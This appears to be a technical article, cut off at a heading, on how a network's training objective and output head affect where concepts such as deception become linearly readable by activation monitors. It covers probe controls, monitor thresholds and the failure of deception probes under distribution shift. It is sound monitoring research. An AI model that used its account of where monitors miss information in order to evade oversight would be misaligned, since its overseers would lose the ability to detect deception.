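# How training objective and output head shape where monitorable concepts sit in a neural network

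## What it means for a concept to sit at a layer

A neural network computes its output in steps, called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. A concept sits at a layer when a simple classifier can read it from the numbers there. The concept might be the breed of a dog in a photograph, the tense of a verb or, in AI safety, whether a language model's answer is deceptive. Safety engineers build small classifiers called *activation monitors*, which run alongside a deployed model and use its internal numbers to flag inputs or outputs of concern.

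Two design choices help determine where a concept sits. The *training objective*, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises, such as the error in predicting the next word. The *output head* is the last part of the network, which turns the final list of numbers into the prediction used to compute the loss. Researchers have varied both and measured the depth at which concepts become readable, mostly for object classes, digits and grammar. There is less evidence on deception and similar concepts, and applying these results to them requires an extra assumption.

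### A network small enough to write out

Consider a network that reads a film review of one or two words and predicts whether the reviewer disliked the film. Its first layer produces three numbers. The first is 1 if the adjective is negative and 0 if it is positive, the second is 1 if the phrase contains "not", and the third is an empty slot holding 0. Such a list, computed at a given layer for a given input, is an *activation*. (In a language model, every position in the text has its own.)

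The second layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1, replaces any negative result with 0 and adds the result to the third slot. The slot therefore becomes 1 only for "not terrible". In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, each layer also adds its output to the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs instead of overwriting it. This sum, which each layer receives as input, is called the *residual stream*.

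The output head multiplies the three final numbers by 4, 4 and −8, sums them and subtracts 2.

| Phrase | Disliked? | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | no | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | −2 |
| terrible | yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| not wonderful | yes | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| not terrible | no | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | −2 |

A logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a score of 2 into a probability of 0.88 and a score of −2 into 0.12. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Here the loss is 0.13 for every phrase. If all the head's weights were zero, the network would output 0.5 each time and the loss would be 0.69. Training adjusts the weights of the layers and the head together to reduce the average loss. In a language model, the head is the *unembedding matrix*,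 which gives a score to each token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the loss measures the error in predicting the next token.

Because this head can only take a weighted sum, training pushes the final activation into a form that a weighted sum can separate. The loss does not require layer 1 to have that form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) makes the same point about image classifiers, that training pushes the last layer to be linearly separable and any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

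### Reading a concept with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network to predict whether a concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe has the form p = σ(w·h + t), where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and t is an offset. The researcher records h at one layer for a set of labelled inputs, fits w and t, and tests the probe on held-out inputs. If it predicts well, the concept is *linearly readable* at that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a depth curve. The concept's *location* is the range of layers where it is linearly readable, together with the layer where the probe predicts best.

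Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the probe labels correctly at a fixed cut-off, usually p = 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe labels three of the five correctly, so accuracy is 0.6. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83.

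In the film-review network, "disliked" is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, meaning it is true when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe at layer 1 can classify all four phrases correctly. With weights w₁ and w₂ and offset t, it would need w₁ + t > 0 for "terrible" and w₂ + t > 0 for "not wonderful", which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2t > 0. It would also need t < 0 for "wonderful" and w₁ + w₂ + t < 0 for "not terrible", which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2t < 0, a contradiction. The best linear cut gets three of the four phrases right. A probe fitted by cross-entropy on equal numbers of each phrase does worse, because its weights end up at zero and it outputs 0.5 for every phrase. At layer 2, weights of 1, 1 and −2 with an offset of −0.5 separate the phrases perfectly.

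Yet the first two numbers at layer 1 already determine the answer, so both layers carry the full one bit of Shannon information about "disliked". *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines another measure, usable information, which does differ between the two layers. It is how much the best achievable loss within a restricted family of predictors falls when the predictor receives the data, compared with receiving nothing. With linear probes as the family, layer 1 holds 0 bits of usable information about "disliked" and layer 2 holds 1. Further processing can create usable information, as decrypting an intercepted message does, even though it can never increase Shannon information.

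We can't locate a concept at a particular depth just by checking whether a layer contains information about it, because any information in a later layer was already in the input. In a transformer, this holds for all positions taken together, but a single position can gain information from others through attention. How well a linear probe can read a concept does change with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the 1,000 object classes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first residual block and 0.31 after the sixteenth.

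Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, ran almost exactly the film-review test on Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer language model, using adjectives with and without negation. The probe scored 0.500 at layer 0, the embedding, where the model has only looked up a fixed vector for each token. It reached 0.73 at layer 4, 0.97 at layer 6 and 1.000 by layer 8.

### Four claims behind one score

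People may infer four different claims from a high probe score: that the information is present at the layer, that it is linearly readable there, that the network uses it, and that a monitor can rely on it for new inputs. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Layer 1 of the film-review network contains the information, but not in a linearly readable form. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports what may be a large-scale case of this. Its probes predict the final answer that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, will give to a multiple-choice question. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, slightly above chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, was right 87.98% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 28.24% when trained on random labels, which counts against the idea that it was working out the answers itself.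 Part of the gap between the linear and attention probes may still come from the additional positions the attention probe reads, rather than from nonlinearity at any single position.

It is easy to build a network in which a concept is linearly readable but unused. Suppose we give the small network a new head that reports only whether the phrase contains "not", and leave layer 2 unchanged. "Disliked" remains perfectly readable, but changing the third number no longer alters the output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created a similar situation by training sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on mixed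 tenses. Because the probe had a hidden layer, the experiment shows that a network can encode information it does not need, but not that the information is linearly readable. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

Language models may even contain linear traces of feature combinations that no task seems to require. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, one commenter suggests this is due to interference, where the model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present and a probe picks up the difference. Another commenter had trouble reproducing the effect on a different model, reaching at most 75% accuracy on the XOR, which is what a probe for a plain "or" would score.

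Only an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and watches the output, can establish that the model uses a concept at a layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares probing with intervention in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. A probe is informative from layer 0 to layer 15, whereas intervening has its largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features most aligned with a truth probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model is determining truth by its early to middle layers. The accuracy is evidence that truth can be read from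 the activations at layer 12, but an intervention is needed to show that the model is determining truth by then.

A monitor can be unreliable even at a layer where the concept is linearly readable and the network uses it. Suppose an engineer fits a probe to layer 2 of the original film-review network but collects only phrases without "not". The second and third numbers are then always 0, so the probe puts all its weight on the first. It scores 100% on these phrases and 0% on phrases with "not". Real failures are less complete. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.63 for a standard probe fitted on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, and scored on another, GSM8K, with the model unchanged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tests probes for misuse in cybersecurity, also lists shifts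 in the inputs as an unsolved difficulty.

When a probe fails on new data, the fault may lie in its fitted weights rather than in the layer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets that the probes had not been trained on. Restricting the probe to a few well-chosen directions made it perform nearly as well as a probe trained on the new data. The directions that the original probe weighted most appeared to encode surface features of its training set.

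A monitor can detect a concept that the network does not use, as long as the concept is readable from the layer's activations and the correlation between the activations and the concept persists. But a probe's score on data similar to its training data does little to predict when that correlation will break.

### Controls for a depth curve

When a probe on text scores high, the first explanation to check is vocabulary. Before the negation test, Leung probed Gemma for plain sentiment and got 1.000 at layer 0, before any layer had run. None of the held-out adjectives had appeared in the probe's training set, which stops a probe from memorising particular words. But "glorious" lies close to "wonderful" among the embedding vectors, so the probe could still read sentiment from the vocabulary. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 language models and found that linear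 probes identify a word's dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers and less well later on, down to about 30% in one model. A label that follows from single words will therefore tend to look like an "early" concept.

One remedy is to use a label that no single word can predict, as in the XOR test. Another is to compare the probe with a baseline that only counts words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat such a baseline by at least ten percentage points.

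To test how much of the score a probe could have produced on its own, researchers shuffle the labels, refit the probe and subtract the new accuracy from the real one. The difference is called *selectivity*. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a stricter version, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words. On the first of two contextual layers in ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. With the linear probe, the second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first, 96.6%, but higher selectivity, 31.4.

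An untrained network provides a further control, because anything a probe reads from random weights must come from the input and random mixing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT, an older language model, with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Its p-value is one plus the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model, divided by 101. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they score significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, but training added no detectable amount to what the words already supplied.

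Training can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probes for memorised text. A Pythia-70M with random weights yields about three fifths of the trained model's average effect, but its curve peaks at depth one, while the trained model's peaks at depth four. Vision models need the same comparison with random weights. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probes an image transformer for the distance between camera and scene. Probes on the trained network do best at layers 5 to 8, while the curve for random weights is flat.

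Comparing networks of different lengths requires *relative depth*, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B has a relative depth of 0.375. The measure assumes that longer networks stretch the same computation evenly, which need not be true. The relative depth at which a concept begins also depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses the first layer with an accuracy of at least 0.6. By that rule, negated sentiment in Leung's experiment begins at layer 2 of 26, a relative depth of 0.08, and reaches its ceiling at layer 8, or 0.31. *Inside the Loop* (2026) uses a selectivity threshold of 0.5, so onsets from the two papers are not directly comparable.

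### From probe to monitor

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built one to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. Because the model already computes its activations, the probe needed only about a millionth of the compute of a separate language model doing the same job. Its average AUROC on development data was above 0.95. On test data, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. A monitor has to work at a particular threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still do badly there.

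Anyone building such a probe has to pick a layer, because w holds one weight for each number in that layer's activation, and the same weights may pick out something else, or nothing, at the next layer. A layer that is too early may encode little beyond vocabulary, while a late one may have lost information that the final prediction does not need. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 0.39, by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the probe on part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

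## What a next-token output layer keeps, drops and makes linear

A language model's output layer multiplies the final activation h by an unembedding matrix W. Each token v gets a score, or *logit*, ℓ_v = w_v·h, where w_v is the row of W for that token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_v = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u), which determine the cross-entropy loss. We can use these formulas to work out which parts of h can affect the loss.

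### Directions that leave every prediction unchanged

Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), so the probabilities don't change. They depend only on the differences between logits, and *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) writes the softmax in terms of those differences. So h can move along any direction n for which Wn has the same entry for every token without changing the prediction or the loss.

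Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the final activation has four numbers, and the rows of the output matrix W are (1, 0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The third number doesn't affect any logit, and the fourth adds the same amount to all three logits, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged. If either number encoded whether the text is sarcastic, a linear probe could detect sarcasm perfectly even though the prediction at that position didn't depend on that number.

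A vocabulary of V tokens has V − 1 independent logit differences, so at most V − 1 independent directions of h can affect the predicted probabilities. With two tokens and an h of 64 numbers, only one of the 64 independent directions does. Modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and activations of a few thousand numbers, so usually every direction has some effect, though some may barely change the logit differences. Most of these models also normalise the final activation before multiplying it by W, so the argument applies exactly to the normalised activation.

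The loss does not change along a null direction, so training on the loss alone creates no pressure to store information there or to remove it.

### What later tokens can still use

In a causal transformer, each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. When position 7 attends to position 3, it receives information from position 3's residual stream at the input to that attention layer.

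After the last attention layer, nothing moves between positions any more. The final activation at position 3 therefore affects only the prediction made at position 3, and the gradient of every later prediction's loss with respect to it is zero. If later tokens need something that the network worked out at position 3, it must be available by the input to the last attention layer. (Later positions can also work it out again from the original tokens.)

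The final activation only has to contain what the next token depends on. Suppose a model's earlier layers already encode a false claim that it will output two sentences later, and the next word is "the" whether or not the claim is false. The loss doesn't require the final activation at this position to keep information about the claim. It doesn't require the model to remove that information either, and information in the residual stream tends to persist until later layers cancel or obscure it.

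The argument also gives little indication of the exact depth at which a concept becomes harder to read. The input to the last attention layer is the output of layer 3 in a four-layer network, but of layer 79 in an 80-layer network. Strictly, then, only the very end of a deep network is free from having to keep information for later tokens. A concept may become harder to read well before that, but this doesn't follow from the argument.

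### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to such information in transformers trained on text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer can't see the current state but can work out the probability of each state given the tokens so far. These probabilities make up the observer's *belief state*.

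Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. When the observer sees x, the belief η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of seeing x and the new beliefs add up to 1. An observer who updates in this way predicts as well as anyone can from the tokens alone.

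Shai and colleagues illustrate this with the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through three states in order: S0 emits 0, S1 emits 1, and SR emits 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Before any tokens arrive, the belief over (S0, S1, SR) is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

If the first token is 1, the process was either in S1, with weight 1/3 × 1, or in SR, with weight 1/3 × 1/2. These weights move to SR and S0 respectively, and dividing them by their sum gives the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is 0, the weight on S0 moves to S1 and half of the weight on SR moves to S0. Both now have weight 1/3, so the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the tokens had instead been 0 and then 1, the observer would know that the process was in SR.

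| Tokens seen | Belief over (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, so the output head can make that prediction without distinguishing between them. For the token after that, the correct predictions are 1/3, 0 and 1, so a network that had lost the distinction everywhere and couldn't recover it from the earlier tokens would have a higher loss.

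### Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR

Shai and colleagues used two other processes in their experiments. They trained transformers with four layers, one attention head per layer, 64 numbers per activation and a context of ten tokens. They then fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct belief states, which the transformers had never been given.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. The regression found this fractal in a two-dimensional plane of the final activation, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the data had a similar error on the rest. A regression fitted to beliefs shuffled among the inputs placed every input at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of fitting a regression on 64 numbers.

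The output head needs information about the beliefs, because each Mess3 belief leads to a different next-token distribution. But this doesn't fully explain why the beliefs are linearly readable. Beliefs are linearly related to next-token probabilities, whereas logits are the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a shared constant, so a network could produce the right logits without storing the beliefs in linear form.

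The other process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Because there are only two tokens, the head uses only one direction of the 64-dimensional final activation. The regression failed at every individual layer, including the final one, and succeeded only on the concatenated activations from all layers.

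To check that this list contained more than next-token predictions, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states recovered by the regression. These distances agreed closely with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and much less with the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31), where R² is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Since the regression was fitted to the true beliefs, the 0.95 mostly reflects the good fit. The lower figure rules out that the network had stored only its next-token predictions. The researchers describe cross-validation and shuffling controls for Mess3. These controls would have been even more useful for RRXOR, where the regression had several times as many inputs.

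If the RRXOR result holds more generally, a monitor that reads only one layer can miss something the network represents across several layers. Shai and colleagues expect that training a network to predict several tokens at once would change how beliefs are spread over the layers.

### Information that persists to the end

Large models can retain distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open-weight language models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. The scores became high in the early to middle layers and stayed high in later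 ones.

In one family of processes, called Wing, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities, as in RRXOR. The activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models had kept more information than they needed to predict the next token. Part of the raw R² may reflect something more generic, because activations from sequences with only short-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores for most process families. But the extra R² on the full processes was larger where the theory predicted it would be.

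The small transformers had at most five hidden states to track. Natural language would involve far more states than an activation has numbers, so Shai and colleagues conclude that a language model would have to compress its beliefs. It could do this by splitting them into parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when the data comes from conditionally independent processes, transformers store a belief about each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, even when they have room for the full joint belief.

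*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents that react to each other. If two agents have three hidden states each and one of them chooses between two actions, the joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 2 − 1 = 17 dimensions, but separate beliefs need only 3 + 3 × 2 − 2 = 7. Linear probes after the last layer of small transformers trained on such data recovered each agent's belief with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one agent's belief with one from another sequence moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the correct new answer, which is evidence that the network used these beliefs. The replacement didn't work on every process the paper tested.

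The network's architecture also affects the form its beliefs take. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attention makes these beliefs update differently from the ideal rule.

### Why the head makes some concepts linear

A low loss doesn't guarantee that beliefs are linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights a person chose by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. For some concepts, however, the output head does enforce linearity at the final layer. Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

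log(p_z / p_z′) = (w_z − w_z′)·h.

The output head already contains a linear probe for every choice between two tokens. Suppose a model is nine times as likely to answer "true" as "false". Then (w_true − w_false)·h = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A linear probe with weights w_true − w_false and no offset would output σ(2.2) ≈ 0.9, the model's probability of "true" given that it picks one of the two.

Most concepts correspond to many tokens. The total probability of all place names, for example, is a sum of exponentials, and its logarithm is generally not linear in h. It becomes nearly linear when the tokens in the group have similar rows in W. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) shows that accurate prediction gives similar rows to tokens that occur in similar contexts, unless they are too rare. Many other place names could replace "Jordan" in "traveled to Jordan", for instance,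 and they all contribute evidence in roughly the same direction.

Wang uses this to derive an upper limit on how much more error a linear probe at the final activation makes than the best possible classifier. The limit falls as the model's predictions improve, as the tokens that indicate the same class lie closer together and as the number of labelled examples grows. It also depends on how well the label matches the evidence from the tokens that could plausibly come next. Place names suit these conditions. Whether an answer is deceptive usually doesn't depend on which word fits in one position, so there is less reason to expect the guarantee to be useful for a deception monitor.

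The loss also leaves some freedom in how the network arranges its activations. If an invertible matrix A turns every h into Ah, and each row w_v changes to (A⁻¹)ᵀw_v, the logits stay the same. The same change to a linear probe's weights preserves its output, so the set of linearly readable concepts doesn't change. But the angles between concepts change, and the old probe weights no longer fit. A probe built for one model could therefore fail on another that makes identical predictions and has equally readable concepts.

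### Which solution gradient descent picks

Many settings of the weights can reach the same low loss, and gradient descent favours some over others. Thrampoulidis studied this by holding the final activations fixed and training only W. For tokens that follow a given context in the training data, gradient descent makes the differences between their logits equal the logarithms of their frequency ratios. Tokens that never follow the context should have zero probability, which softmax can't reach with finite logits, so the weights keep growing. Their direction approaches the one that separates tokens that follow the context from those that never do by the widest margin.

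Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, let the activations vary too, treating each as a free list of numbers instead of the output of a network. Near the lowest possible loss, contexts that can be followed by the same set of tokens end up with activations pointing in the same direction, even if the tokens' frequencies differ. The frequencies remain in a separate component that doesn't keep growing. A four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128 numbers per activation showed the predicted pattern when trained on simplified children's stories to within roughly 0.0001 of the lowest possible loss. The analysis doesn't cover large language models, because they have far more tokens in their vocabularies than numbers per activation. Where it does apply, a distinction can also fade at the end of a network when both versions of a context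 allow the same continuations.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes each token by m yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female, and assumes that different combinations of concepts lead to different tokens. The concepts may depend on each other. A context fixes some of them and leaves the rest unknown. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". Lookup tables give each context d a vector f(d), corresponding to the final activation, and each token c a vector g(c), corresponding to a row of W. The model predicts the next token with softmax(f(d)·g(c)).

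In this model, a concept is linear if switching it on always moves g in the same direction, whatever the values of the other concepts. For example, the move from "king" to "queen" must be parallel to the move from "man" to "woman". Δ_c denotes the move when the other concepts have the values in c. One of their theorems assumes that the model's log-odds for the concept are the same constant in every context that leaves the concept open, as they would be for correct predictions if all the concepts were independent. These log-odds equal f(d)·Δ_c, up to sign. If they are the same for "king" and "man", then f(d)·(Δ_king − Δ_man) = 0 for every such context. The two moves can therefore differ only in directions orthogonal to f(d) for all these contexts, and they are parallel once we ignore those directions.

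Constant log-odds are unlikely in real language, where concepts such as gender and profession are correlated. Jiang and colleagues therefore also examine a simplified part of the training problem with only two contexts, one that fixes the concept as present and one that fixes it as absent. In each context, the model has to make the wrong value's probability approach zero. If the context vectors are held fixed, learning each Δ_c is the same two-class problem, and gradient descent turns them all towards the direction of the same widest-margin solution, so their cosine similarity approaches 1. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two context vectors comes to point in that direction too. This last result is the relevant one for probes because it concerns activations and not just the rows of W.

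Another theorem applies to two concepts with no chain of dependence linking them. If the model has learned certain probabilities exactly, the token direction for one concept is perpendicular to the context direction for the other.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine similarities were between 0.97 and 1.00, even though the log-odds assumption generally didn't hold. The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B is weaker. Among the directions of 27 token-level concepts, those of related concepts were more similar than the others to the change in activation between French and Spanish versions of a sentence, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

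### How data, targets and depth set the degree of linearity

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat linearity as a matter of degree and track it during training. Their inputs are squares and circles, each red or blue. They compute the difference between the average activations for squares and circles, once among red inputs and once among blue ones. They measure linearity by α, the cosine similarity of these two differences.

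The value of α affects whether a monitor's probe works outside its training conditions. If a probe learns shape from red examples only, its error rate on blue examples is approximately Φ(−rα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is half the distance between the blue classes divided by the spread of their scores. With r = 2, the error is 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5 and 50% when α = 0.

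To solve the training process exactly, they assume a network with no nonlinearities, a squared-error loss, an output layer that is always optimal for the current activations, and data that treats the two shapes and the two colours symmetrically. They then define ν as the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour divided by the strength of shape itself, which gives α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs have one such ratio, ν_x, and the training targets have another, ν_y. For a network with one hidden layer, training ends at

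α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.02, then α is 0.33 in the inputs, 0.96 in the targets and 0.82 in the hidden layer. If either ν_x or ν_y is zero, the hidden layer becomes perfectly linear. Ordinary class labels have ν_y = 0 when they name the shape and the colour separately.

If the layers also share the work equally, ν changes by the same factor from each layer to the next, and the last of L hidden layers has ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)). With the same inputs and targets and three hidden layers, α rises from 0.33 in the input to 0.63, 0.82 and 0.91. Depth raises α here because the targets are more linear than the inputs. With ν_x = 0.1 and ν_y = 0.5, α would fall from 0.82 in the input to 0.50 in the third layer. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction can have a sizeable ν_y, because each target is a sample from a range of possible tokens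 and nobody designed it to isolate a concept.

When shape is stronger than the exclusive-or in inputs and targets combined (ν_x ν_y < 1), α typically rises above its final value during training and later falls back. With smaller initial weights, α gets closer to 1 and stays there longer. Since real training stops after a limited time, a model may be more linear than the formula for the end of training implies.

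Yang and colleagues prove that adding a sigmoid-like nonlinearity or a leaky ReLU to a very wide network with one hidden layer never brings α closer to 1 and usually moves it further away. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, while a leaky ReLU only shrinks them. With ReLU, the outcome depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so even targets with ν_y = 0 give perfect linearity only if ν_x is at most 1.

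Some of these predictions were tested on larger networks. In small image classifiers, α was higher in later layers and in deeper networks. In DINOv3, an image transformer, α also rose from layer to layer, and removing the nonlinearity just before the point of measurement raised it or left it unchanged at every layer. Removing the nonlinearity just before the final residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, made all 18 measured concepts more linear, but improved the accuracy of probes on new examples by only about one percentage point on average. These concepts were defined by translating words between languages.

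### What the theories leave out about middle layers

These theories mostly describe the final activation. Jiang and colleagues use lookup tables, so their model has no layers. Thrampoulidis takes the activations as given, and Zhao and colleagues let them take any value. Wang considers how repeated layers could build up the final activation, but the guarantee for linear probes applies only to the final activation itself.

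Yang and colleagues have a formula for every layer, but their exact solutions apply to networks without attention, token positions or a residual stream. In those solutions α either rises steadily with depth or falls steadily, so no concept can be most linear in a middle layer. Yet McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the layer for their high-stakes probe, and the chosen layer was at a relative depth of 0.39. Probe accuracy is a different measure from α because it also depends on how far apart the classes are, but the formula gives no reason to expect a middle layer to be best.

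Belief-state theory allows such a peak, because information needed only to predict later tokens can fade after the last attention layer that uses it. The theory doesn't specify which layer that will be. In a transformer, a middle layer's activation contributes to the prediction at its own position and, through attention, to predictions at later positions. The theories of linearity model only the first contribution, so an engineer can't use them to predict at which layer a concept such as deception will become linear, or whether it will still be linear in the final layer.

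## Next-token, masked-token and translation training compared

Theory settles little about middle layers, so the evidence has to come from experiments that train networks on different objectives and measure every layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers on three objectives, using the same sentences, architecture and initial weights for each. This is one of the oldest such experiments, and its networks are tiny by current standards, but later comparisons have rarely held as much constant.

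### One transformer, three objectives

The first network was a next-token model, and the second was a masked language model. Training the second involves picking 15% of the tokens at random and replacing most of them with a mask symbol or a random token. The network learns to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. The third was a translation model, in which an *encoder* processes an English sentence and a separate *decoder* generates the German one. Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder, whose final layer feeds the decoder and does not predict tokens directly.

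They wanted to know how much an activation reveals about the token at its position. Each activation has 512 numbers and hardly any two are identical, so simple counting wouldn't work. Instead they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 commonest tokens and, at each layer, sorted the activations into 10,000 clusters of near neighbours. They then estimated the mutual information between token t and cluster c,

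I = Σ p(t, c) log₂ [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of token and cluster. Suppose the only tokens are "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of the two words, the cluster gives the word away and I is 1 bit. If every cluster has a nine-to-one mixture, I is 0.53 bits, and with even mixtures it is 0.

Clusters follow the directions in which activations vary most, so every cluster could mix "is" and "was" even if a small but consistent difference let a linear probe tell them apart perfectly.

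In the next-token model, information about the current token fell with depth. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less, presumably because the decoder needs the identity of each word it translates. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the network has to predict the token at that position. Attention can supply the missing information from other positions.

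Voita and colleagues also measured information about the target, the token the model had to predict. For the masked model, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so the input and target differed. In both language models, information about the input fell while information about the target rose.

As a check that didn't depend on the clusters, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, mixed each set with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and counted how many of an activation's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The curves looked much like the first ones.

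Grammatical information showed a related pattern, peaking below the top layer under both objectives. The researchers used supertags, labels for the kinds of phrase a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-token model, the left half of the tag became more important over the first layers, then less important as the right half, which concerns words still to come, emerged. In the masked model, the whole tag mattered less in the upper layers. The paper relates this to earlier probes of recurrent networks. In those probes, phrase labels became easier and then harder to read with depth in a language model, but kept getting easier to read up to the top layer of a translation encoder.

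### What else differed between the three

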